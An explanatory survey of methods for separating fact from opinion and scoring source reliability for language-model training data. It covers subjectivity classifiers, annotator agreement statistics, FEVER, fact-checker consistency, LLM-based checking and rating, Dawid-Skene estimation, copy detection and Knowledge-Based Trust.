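Computational linguists call this step subjectivity detection, and Janyce Wiebe did much of the early work. In *Development and Use of a Gold-Standard Data Set for Subjectivity Classifications* (1999), Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara had several judges label about 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The judges were to label a sentence objective if the writer mainly meant to report something as fact, and subjective if the writer mainly meant to express an opinion, an evaluation or a guess. The researchers trained a program on simple signs, such as whether the sentence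 contained a pronoun, an adjective, a number or a verb like "could". The program was right about 72 percent of the time, more than 20 points better than always guessing the more common label.

These signs concern writing style. "NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio" is false, but it reads as plain reporting and is objective by Wiebe's definition. Subjectivity detection can therefore find sentences that state claims, but those claims still need checking.

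A program that separates factual statements from opinions learns from human labels, so it matters whether people can tell the two apart. In 2018 Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* tested this on 5,035 American adults. Each person saw five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline ones, all about politics and current events. The instructions defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, "whether you think it is accurate or not". Pew tried several wordings to keep people from treating the task as a quiz about what is true.

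Random guessing would get at least three of five statements right half the time. On the factual statements, 78 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans got at least three right. Pew considered the overall results only a little better than guessing, and roughly a quarter of people got most or all of a set wrong. Among those who followed politics closely, 36 percent identified all five factual statements, compared with 17 percent of those who knew little about politics.

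People's mistakes tended to follow their politics. 89 percent of Democrats classified "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, but only 63 percent of Republicans did. The opinion that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the US economy was classified as factual by 37 percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans. In a follow-up question, people who had called a statement factual overwhelmingly said it was also accurate, and people who had mistaken a factual statement for an opinion mostly disagreed with it. So despite the careful wording, many people seem to have labelled statements by whether they believed them. Pew chose statements that appeal to one side or the other, and people would presumably do better on uncontested ones, such as the boiling point of acetone, but developers need labels most for contested statements.

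### Agreement beyond chance

Since nobody has an independent answer key for fact and opinion, researchers usually give the same sentences to several labellers and count how often they agree. The raw count can mislead. Suppose two people label 100 sentences as factual or opinion and agree on 80 of them. That sounds good, but they would agree on many sentences even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

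kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. If two people each label 50 of 100 sentences factual, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If each labels 90 factual, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| | Each calls 50 factual | Each calls 90 factual |
|---|---|---|
| Both say factual | 40 | 80 |
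| Both say opinion | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two related measures, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, measure agreement among larger groups of labellers.

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when one label dominates. *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2021) reports a low kappa even though its annotators agreed almost completely, so it uses an alternative called Gwet's AC1. In the 90-factual example, AC1 is about 0.76. The better measure depends on what the labels are for. The two labellers in that example never picked out the same opinion, so kappa is more useful to someone who wants to find the opinions, because its low value warns that neither labeller can be relied on for that.

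A high kappa can hide the same problem. In *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023), a computer scientist and a linguist who specialises in media bias sorted 6,191 news sentences into factual, biased and quotation. Their kappa was 0.82, which most researchers would consider excellent. But the linguist labelled 546 sentences biased, and the computer scientist agreed on only 261 of them and labelled nearly all the rest factual. The two judges who settled the disputes mostly chose "biased". Quotations and plain reports are common and easy to recognise, which raises kappa. Slanted sentences are harder to label, and they matter more here because a careless pipeline would certify them as fact.

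### The CheckThat! competitions

CheckThat! is a yearly competition in automated fact-checking. Its labelling guidelines, as *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) quotes them, count opinions, sarcasm, exhortations and loaded rhetoric as subjective. They count factual statements as objective, along with opinions that the writer reports from someone else, such as "The minister called the plan a disaster". This fits contextualization well, as long as later steps keep the attribution to the minister.

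The labellers themselves may not have applied this rule consistently. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) includes two examples from the Ukrainian data that both look like reported opinions but have different labels. A vice-chancellor's belief that European regulation is not coping is labelled subjective, while Trump's remark that Europe has a big problem with immigration is labelled objective.

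The organisers score programs by macro F1, which *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) sets out. For each label, precision is the share of sentences given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of sentences deserving the label that get it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a program can't do well by ignoring the rarer one. The English test had 215 objective sentences and 85 subjective ones. A program that called all 300 objective would be right 72 percent of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.42. The winning English entry scored 0.81. A program that mislabelled 48 sentences, 24 of each kind, would have an error rate of 16 percent and score 0.80.

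| Language | Best macro F1 in 2025 | Agreement among labellers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| English | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Polish | 0.69 | Only one labeller |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | Only one labeller |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The agreement figures are kappas or alphas, and all of them are modest. This makes the programs' scores hard to interpret, since some of the sentences counted as errors must be ones that a second group of people would have labelled as the program did. Using a large language model did not remove the difficulty. The CheckThat! Lab (2025) programme describes the entry from the French institute CEA-LIST as an evaluation of large language models for detecting bias and opinion. The team came first in Arabic and Polish, third in English with a score of 0.77, and tenth in Ukrainian. Tools for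 journalists have similar error rates. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) highlights subjective sentences with a classifier from 2023 that scored 0.78 in English, and lets the user adjust the confidence threshold for marking a sentence.

### FEVER, a large set of checked claims

Once a program has found a factual claim, it has to find evidence and reach a verdict. Much of the research on this uses FEVER, a collection of 185,445 short claims. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built it from sentences in the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators wrote claims based on these sentences and then altered the claims, for example by negating them, replacing a person or place, or making them more general. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence searched Wikipedia and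 labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified their answer.

FEVER's annotators were not allowed to use what they knew from elsewhere. Wikipedia described Shakira as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled "not enough info", because a person can have two citizenships. This rule makes the labels more consistent but limits what they mean. "Supported" means that Wikipedia supported the claim in June 2017. Under the strict definition of a verified fact, that support counts as a statement by Wikipedia's editors.

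Within those limits the labels are good. Five people each labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, with agreement of 0.68 by Fleiss' kappa. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 claims and found the wrong label on only 4, although in other cases the recorded evidence was incomplete. Regular annotators recorded only 72 percent of the evidence found by expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition in which people reviewed any new evidence that the competing programs found and added it to the test data, so the programs helped to complete the human labels.

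FEVER's claims are much easier to check than most claims on the web. They average about nine words, and *CFEVER* (2024) cites a finding that 87 percent of them need only one Wikipedia page. Annotators also discarded 6.6 percent of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", as too vague. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) used real political claims, and its annotators worked from articles in which journalists had already laid out the evidence. They agreed more on the verdict (a kappa of 0.64, not far below FEVER's) than on which sentences in the article counted as evidence (0.44).

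### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

Journalists have to find the evidence themselves and deal with politicians who choose their words carefully. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had rated only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on ratings such as "Half True" and "Mostly False". *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024), an article on The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian site hostile to fact-checkers, reports that the two gave the same rating to 49 of 77 shared claims, a kappa of 0.47. When an earlier draft of Lim's study led to mocking headlines, Poynter (2017) pointed out that no claim in it had received the best rating from one organisation and the worst from the other. Most disagreements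 were between neighbouring ratings.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable result with more data in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They collected 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, and used a program to match claims across the two. Of 749 matching claims, 521 had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

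| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses a finer scale, with ratings such as "Satire" | 98 |
| The two looked at different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were not really the same | 57 |
| One had checked earlier, when the evidence was thinner | 13 |
| The verdicts contradict each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned Ben Carson, a Republican politician who wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both rated a claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes chose "Mostly True" because it took him to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because it thought "anyone" could include any American.

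Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is very high, with one conflict in 749 pairs. This is too generous a measure for training labels. In 2022 a rumour claimed that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay raise. Snopes rated it "False", and PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because Congress had raised office budgets. Both understood the facts in the same way, but a dataset would have to record one label or the other. Excluding the 57 pairs that were not the same claim and ignoring differences in rating scale, 73 of the remaining 692 pairs (about one in ten) still differ in focus, timing or verdict.

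The claims in these comparisons are also probably easier to check than average, because two organisations both chose to check them. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that several organisations often check the same stories, apparently the most prominent ones and those easiest to debunk. Markowitz and colleagues found near-complete agreement between the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact on whether statements by Donald Trump were true or false, but the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading. The two organisations' ratings of how false a statement was had a correlation of only 0.45.

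Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this selection by having three professionals research the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had picked. All three chose the same rating (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49 percent of the articles, and each chose a different rating for 9 percent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38, and agreement was lower on political articles than on others. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because a whole article is harder to rate than a single claim and Facebook had selected for doubtful material. Still, a developer labelling a corpus would have to rate whatever claims it contained, much as these professionals had to rate the articles they were given.

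Untrained labellers agree even less. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.07 to 0.13 among crowd workers who judged statements that professionals had already checked. Averaging ratings helps a great deal, however. Allen and colleagues showed headlines and opening lines to 1,128 Americans and formed politically balanced groups. When most of the professionals considered one article true but not the other, a group of 26 ranked the first higher 86 percent of the time. But a crowd that predicts the professionals' ratings well will also reproduce any mistakes they share.

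Researchers had already argued about what agreement between fact-checkers shows. Uscinski and Butler claimed that fact-checkers treat political facts as unambiguous when they are often open to interpretation. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of their examples came from outlets that don't check facts regularly. She compared three dedicated fact-checking organisations' verdicts on claims in presidential campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives agreement of 95 to 100 percent for every pair in 2008 and 2012. Amazeen took this as a sign that the fact-checkers had the facts right.

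Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well. He also pointed out, according to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, that almost none of the ratings were "true". Amazeen had counted every degree of falsehood as the same verdict, so fact-checkers who rate nearly everything as partly false will nearly always agree. Her correction for chance gave an alpha of 0.66. If that figure and the 95 percent describe the same claims, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 85 percent.

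Uscinski is right that agreement doesn't establish truth, as the biologists' shared count of 48 chromosomes showed. But he offered bias as a possible explanation for agreement without showing that it was the actual one, and bias poorly explains agreement on, say, whether Congress raised its own salaries. He also allowed that fact-checking could be useful if journalists kept to verifiable claims and consistent methods, which would be a sensible rule for labelling training data too. A professional fact-checker's verdict on a budget figure is good evidence, but a verdict on whether a tax cut caused a recovery is better recorded as the fact-checker's claim.

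### Language models as fact-checkers

Language models can now carry out all five steps at far lower cost than people. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a model to split long answers into single facts, search Google for each one and decide whether the results supported it. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the model correct in 76. If the model was right wherever it agreed with the annotators, its error rate was about 7 percent, and the annotators' was higher. The facts came from answers to encyclopedia-style questions, so they were easy to search for.

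Real-world claims were much harder for programs to check in 2025. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) used claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Teams could use only openly released models that run on a single graphics card, with at most a minute per claim. The winning program gave both the right verdict and adequate evidence for 33 percent of the claims. The rest may include correct verdicts with inadequate evidence, but those are of little use for certifying facts.

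In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including some with web search and step-by-step reasoning, on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. They report that standard models did poorly, reasoning helped very little, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When they gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the average macro F1 more than tripled. The summaries nearly give away the answer, but the result suggests that the models' typical mistake was failing to find or recognise the deciding evidence, and that they could use it once they had it.

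A perfect score in such a test would also be suspicious. Professional fact-checkers gave the same rating on 64 percent of shared claims in Lim's study and 70 percent in Lee's. A model that researched every claim independently and well would probably disagree with PolitiFact about as often as another good fact-checker does. Developers have released considerably stronger models since these tests, and those models probably make fewer mistakes, especially in searching.

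### What checking a whole corpus would take

Suppose a pretraining corpus has 15 trillion tokens and one checkable claim for every 50 tokens, or roughly every two sentences. That makes 300 billion claims. The number of claims per token is a guess, and all the totals below rise or fall with it.

Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim. At two and a half minutes each, labelling every claim once would take 12.5 billion hours. That is a year's work for about 7 million full-time workers at 1,800 hours each, and at $15 an hour it would cost nearly $190 billion. Having three people label each claim to measure agreement would triple these figures.

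Professional fact-checkers could not check training data at this scale. Snopes and PolitiFact together published about 3,350 fact-checks a year in the period Lee and colleagues studied, so 300 billion checks would take them about 90 million years. *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022) found that fact-checkers still did most of their work by hand, which limited how much they could check. The profession is not growing much either. In a survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations described in Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), nearly half had lost revenue and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year.

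Computers make the job feasible. Wei and colleagues' system cost about 19 cents per answer, and each answer contained around 32 facts, so the cost was about 0.6 cents per fact. At that price, checking 300 billion claims would cost $1.8 billion. A program that used the full minute per claim allowed in the AVeriTeC competition would need 5 billion hours on a graphics card, or $2.5 billion at a rental price of 50 cents an hour.

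Most of the expense could disappear if the developer already has the relevant evidence at hand and uses a small model to read it. Assume a model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token and processes 2,000 tokens per claim, including the evidence. With the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the total is

2 × 10 billion × 2,000 × 300 billion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

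This is about a third of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Merging repeated claims would reduce the number of operations, perhaps by a factor of ten if nine in ten claims are repeats. A large developer could supply this much computation, although finding the right evidence for each claim would require more.

Accuracy is then the harder problem. Suppose that 10 percent of the claims are false, and that the checker misjudges 5 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones. It would certify 258 billion claims, of which 1.5 billion, or about 1 in 170, would be false. A developer who wants each certified claim to have at least a 99.9 percent chance of being true would need a checker that accepts fewer than 1 in 100 false claims. A checker that relies on web search would also make systematic errors, because it is most likely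 to accept falsehoods that many pages repeat.

Checking a sample from each source would take far less work. A thousand claims from each of the 100,000 largest websites comes to 100 million checks, one three-thousandth of the total. With fewer checks to do, a developer could do each one more carefully and use the results to estimate how far to trust the rest of each site.

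## Estimating how far a source can be trusted

If a developer checks a thousand randomly chosen claims from a website and finds 950 correct, the site's overall accuracy is very probably within 1.5 percentage points of 95 percent. But a corpus contains text from millions of smaller sites that nobody will sample, and even the checkers have to rely on other sources. Statisticians can estimate reliability without checking any claims, using only the pattern of agreement among sources.

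### Scoring sources without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with medical records, where several clinicians may assess the same patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and each clinician's error rates together. For websites it would go like this:

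1. For each claim, take the majority's answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. Score each source by how often it matches these guesses.
3. Estimate the truth of each claim again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores. The result is now a probability.
4. Score the sources again using these probabilities, and repeat until the scores stop changing.

Suppose site A is right about 90 percent of yes-or-no claims, sites B and C are each right about 60 percent, and they make their mistakes independently, but nobody knows these figures. The majority's answer matches A on 82 percent of claims and B and C on 76 percent each, so these first scores make the sites look much more alike than they are. When B and C both contradict A, the scores imply a probability of only 0.69 that B and C are right. That uncertainty lowers the scores of B and C more than A's. By the sixth re-weighting the estimate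 favours A in such disputes, and after many more rounds of this procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", the scores settle at 90, 60 and 60.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds up the Dawid-Skene algorithm by keeping only the most likely answer at each step. In this example, the faster version would never change the majority vote's answer, because it discards the uncertainty that eventually changes the result in the original algorithm.

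The information comes from how often each pair of sites agrees. Here A agrees with B on 58 percent of claims and with C on 58 percent, while B and C agree with each other on only 52 percent. If two independent sources are right with probabilities a and b, and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, then

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Three sites give three such equations, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 solve them. So do 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, because three sites that are usually wrong can agree with one another just as often as three that are usually right. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that sources are generally better than chance. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build this into their software as a weak initial assumption that each rater is right 60 percent of the time. The assumption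 is reasonable for birth dates but fails on any subject where most of the available sources share a misconception.

With only two sources, the method has one equation for two unknowns, so it needs outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to merge labels from two language models, and started the calculation from 400 human labels.

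The full method also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which shows what kind of mistake a source tends to make. *BayesPath* (2026) applied a version of it to a program that identifies tissue in microscope slides. Without using the correct labels, the method detected that the program often mislabeled heart tissue as muscle, and a comparison with the correct labels confirmed this.

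### When sources copy one another

Now take a single claim on which A says yes while B and C say no, and suppose their accuracy is known. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of yes:

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4

The good source outweighs the two mediocre ones, with odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, that its answer is correct. If C copied its answer from B, C adds no evidence, and the odds become 9 × 2/3, which is 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.86.

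Counting copies as independent sources can change the verdict if there are enough of them. If n sites carry B's answer, the calculated odds in favour of yes are 9 × (2/3)ⁿ. These odds are 1.2 to 1 with five sites but 0.79 to 1 with six, which changes the verdict to no. With twenty sites, the calculated probability of yes is about 1 in 370, even though only A and B ever looked into the matter. Copying also distorts the scores, since copies always agree with each other and so appear reliable.

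The procedure assumes that answers are independent once the truth is given, as *ExeCRE* (2026) states for its own use of the method on computer code. This assumption is often false on the web, so a usable method has to detect copying. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with five sources that list where five computer scientists work.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
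|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

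Source 1 is right about all five researchers. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added a mistake of its own. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. Sources 1 and 2 also agree on three entries, but all three are correct, and accurate sources will agree on correct entries. Sources 3, 4 and 5 share errors, which is much harder to explain without copying.

Suppose, in their model, that each source is right 80 percent of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80 percent of its entries from the original. Two independent sources will give the same wrong answer to a question 0.4 percent of the time, and a copier and its original about 16 percent of the time. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. On yes-or-no questions, which have only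 one wrong answer, a shared error multiplies the odds by about 4. Copying is therefore easier to detect from names, dates and quantities than from yes-or-no answers.

But recognising shared errors requires already knowing which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues estimate the truths, the sources' accuracy and the copying together in repeated rounds. They found it essential to account for copying from the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source's errors can win the initial vote and then look like truths that many sources share.

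They tested this on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote gave the right list for 71 percent. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79 percent, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. The shops that others copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among the ten most copied was right only 58 percent of the time.

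Copying between two bookshops is a fairly easy case. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes harder ones, in which sites copy from copies or several sites draw on the same original. Developers usually remove near-identical pages before pretraining, but a paraphrase of a press release can get past the filter and look like new evidence. People can also make the same mistake without copying any text. The biologists who counted 48 chromosomes, for example, may have done so because they expected to see 48.

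We can discount copies and still keep minority views. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and Dong (2009) argue in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* that trying to make the web consistent would be a mistake, since people must be able to disagree. A single dissenter who has investigated independently should count for more than the tenth copy of the common view.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

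In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to score web sources by how many of their facts were correct. PageRank, Google's older measure, relies on links from other pages. The researchers started with 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. Each fact had three parts, as in (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

The extraction programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained. For example, a program might take "A, the president of B" as evidence that A is a citizen of B, which is a mistake if B is a company. If the researchers had blamed the page for every error, they would have underrated many accurate sites.

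Their example has eight pages. Four state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and between them report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so counting reports gives a tie. The researchers' model first estimates whether each page makes the statement, given which programs reported it and how often each program misreads pages or misses statements. Most reports of "Kenya" from pages that don't state it come from the two worst programs, so the model treats those reports as misreadings. It then estimates the true nationality from what the pages state. If each page is right 60 percent of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, four pages against two give "USA" a probability of 99.5 percent.

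More than a billion pages yielded only one fact each, too little to judge a page by. The researchers pooled these small pages with others from the same site, and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

The researchers checked 100 websites rated above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, so the method was finding accurate sites that were not popular. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Most of the highly rated sites that failed the check had earned their scores with trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films kept stating that the films were in Hindi.

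The method can run without any known facts, but it worked much better with some. When the researchers set the initial scores using Freebase, a large public database of facts, the average squared error of the probabilities fell by about half, from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied most of the answers used to grade this test, so the true gain may be smaller. The researchers did not solve the problem of sources copying from one another, because the techniques that detected copying among a few hundred bookshops were too slow for billions of pages.

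### Ratings by experts and by Wikipedia's editors

Several organisations rate news sites by hand. One company, NewsGuard, scores them out of 100 using nine criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, these include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. NewsGuard counts sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

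*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared NewsGuard with five other sets of expert ratings, covering 11,520 sites in all. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and a single scale from good to bad accounted for most of the variation. In the combined ranking, Reuters ranked highest and Natural News, a site known for false health claims, ranked lowest.

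The experts agree less about individual scores than about the general order. On a common scale from 0 to 1, five of the rating sets put Fox News between 0.48 and 0.61. But Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets for accuracy and political lean, gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while a panel of fact-checkers gave it 0.03. A developer who removed every site below 0.6 would keep or remove Common Dreams depending on which of these two sets they used. Combining the sets evens out the peculiarities of each, though Lin and colleagues point out that it can't remove a bias shared by all of them.

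These scores also can't be used directly as probabilities in Bayes' rule. Much of a NewsGuard score depends on how a site is run, so a score of 57 doesn't mean that 57 percent of the site's claims are true. A developer would have to check claims from sites at each score to find out how often such sites are right. A score for a whole site can also be misleading about individual articles, because unreliable sites often republish accurate stories from agencies such as the Associated Press.

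Wikipedia's editors maintain a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. A source normally gets onto the list after at least two substantial noticeboard discussions or one formal request for comment, which is open to any editor. A volunteer then sums up the outcome, and is supposed to go by the strength of the arguments rather than the number of votes. The main verdicts are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should hardly ever cite a deprecated source, such as the British newspaper the *Daily Mail*, which they deprecated in 2017.

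Anyone can read the arguments behind these verdicts, and editors can reopen a case when a source changes, which makes the list easier to challenge than a private company's score. But the verdicts depend on which editors choose to take part, and the list leaves out excellent sources that nobody has argued about. Usefully, some verdicts vary by subject. For example, editors rate Fox News as less trustworthy on politics and science than on other news.

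### Language models as raters

Language models can rate far more sites than people can. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only a site's web address and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1. The 2025 revision of their paper covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the combined expert ratings from Lin and colleagues.

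The high agreement among models may be another case of copying. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site in their training data, which probably overlaps a lot. If so, a developer who averaged nine models would have far fewer than nine independent opinions. Some of the shared mistakes were simple. For example, five of the nine models took aldf.com, which belonged to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, which is better than guessing when a model has little information.

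Compared with the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites too favourably relative to right-leaning ones. Telling a model it was a Republican made it favour right-leaning sites, and telling it that it was an independent removed most of the original lean and brought its scores somewhat closer to the experts'.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three openly available models with experts and the public. For 27 American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, but only 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' trust in the outlets and between about zero and −0.24 with Republicans' trust. The expert ratings themselves correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and −0.47 with Republicans', so part of the models' apparent lean could come from agreeing with the experts.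 Two of the models also named Media Bias/Fact Check in some of their explanations, so they may have been recalling its ratings rather than judging the outlets.

Neither comparison can show whether the experts are right. If left-leaning outlets in the sample make fewer false claims, a fair rating will favour them. To find out, people would have to check a random sample of claims from each outlet, preferably without knowing which outlet made them.

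### Scoring the text itself

A new site has no reputation, so it would help to judge its reliability from the writing alone. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to give any text a reliability score between 0.1 and 1. They used more than 140,000 statements from articles. Each statement started with its outlet's score, a weighted average of ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Every BBC article, for example, started at 0.9.

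Most of the articles came from well-rated outlets, so the researchers damaged some of them to create examples of unreliable text. They altered or deleted numbers, replaced words with their opposites, repeated or shuffled words, and added spelling mistakes or nonsense. They then used three language models to estimate what share of the original information could still be recovered, and multiplied the outlet's score by that share. The share was 50 percent for altered numbers and 95 percent for repeated words, so a BBC article would score 0.45 with its numbers changed and about 0.86 with some words repeated.

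A model could do well on this task by recognising each outlet's style and memorising its rating. To prevent this, Chandra and colleagues used a source-disjoint test, in which no outlet appears in both the training and test data. The model's scores were off by 0.09 on average, and it never placed a text from the lowest range in the highest, or the reverse.

Because the training and test articles came from different sources, the model could not rely on memorised outlets. It could still have simply learned to spot damage, since the researchers damaged both sets of articles in the same ways. Scrambled or misspelled text is easy to spot without knowing anything about the subject, but a fluent lie contains no such signs. When the researchers used the scores to sort claims from other collections into reliable and unreliable, the model was right on 82 percent of claims from Snopes, 78 percent from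 PolitiFact and 75 percent from FEVER, three to four points better than the best comparison system on each. That is some evidence that it learned more than how to spot damage, but the model is too inaccurate to certify facts. Developers could still attach such scores to pretraining documents, provided that models learn to use them.

### Claims that nobody can check

All of these methods depend on claims that somebody can check or that many sources report. Their main weakness is the assumption that a source is about as reliable on everything else. In January 1954, American tobacco companies claimed in an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The same companies presumably reported their sales figures accurately, since auditors and tax officials could check them. A method that scored the companies on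 sales, addresses and dates would have rated them highly and then given their statement about cancer far too much weight.

Suppose a source is right on 95 percent of checkable claims but no better than chance on a disputed subject where it has money at stake. It makes a claim about that subject, and the prior odds that the claim is true are 1 to 10. Using the 95 percent figure raises the odds to 19 to 10, or a probability of about 0.66. Using the correct figure of 50 percent leaves the probability at about 0.09.

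People can also exploit the assumption. A propaganda site could publish accurate weather and football results for years to earn a high score, then use that score to spread a few false stories that matter. Honest sources have a milder version of the problem. The chemist Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds, but later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Controlled trials did not support this claim.

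Scoring a source separately on each subject, as Wikipedia's editors do with Fox News, solves part of the problem. *Knowledge-Based Trust* can score a site's birth dates separately from its nationalities, but only if it has enough facts of each type. If nobody can yet check the claims on a subject, a developer has nothing to base a score on. The developer could partly make up for this by scoring sources on what they wrote about questions that have since been settled, such as smoking in 1954, or a forecast before its date arrived. This tests sources on claims that were hard to check at the time. But settled questions may be easier than those still open, and many of today's sources did not exist in 1954.

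## What happens when training text carries labels and sources

A developer who has sorted statements into facts and claims, or scored their sources, can add the result to each piece of training text as a label. The label may have no effect, because pretraining penalizes a model only for failing to predict text. A label changes what the model learns only if it makes the text easier to predict.

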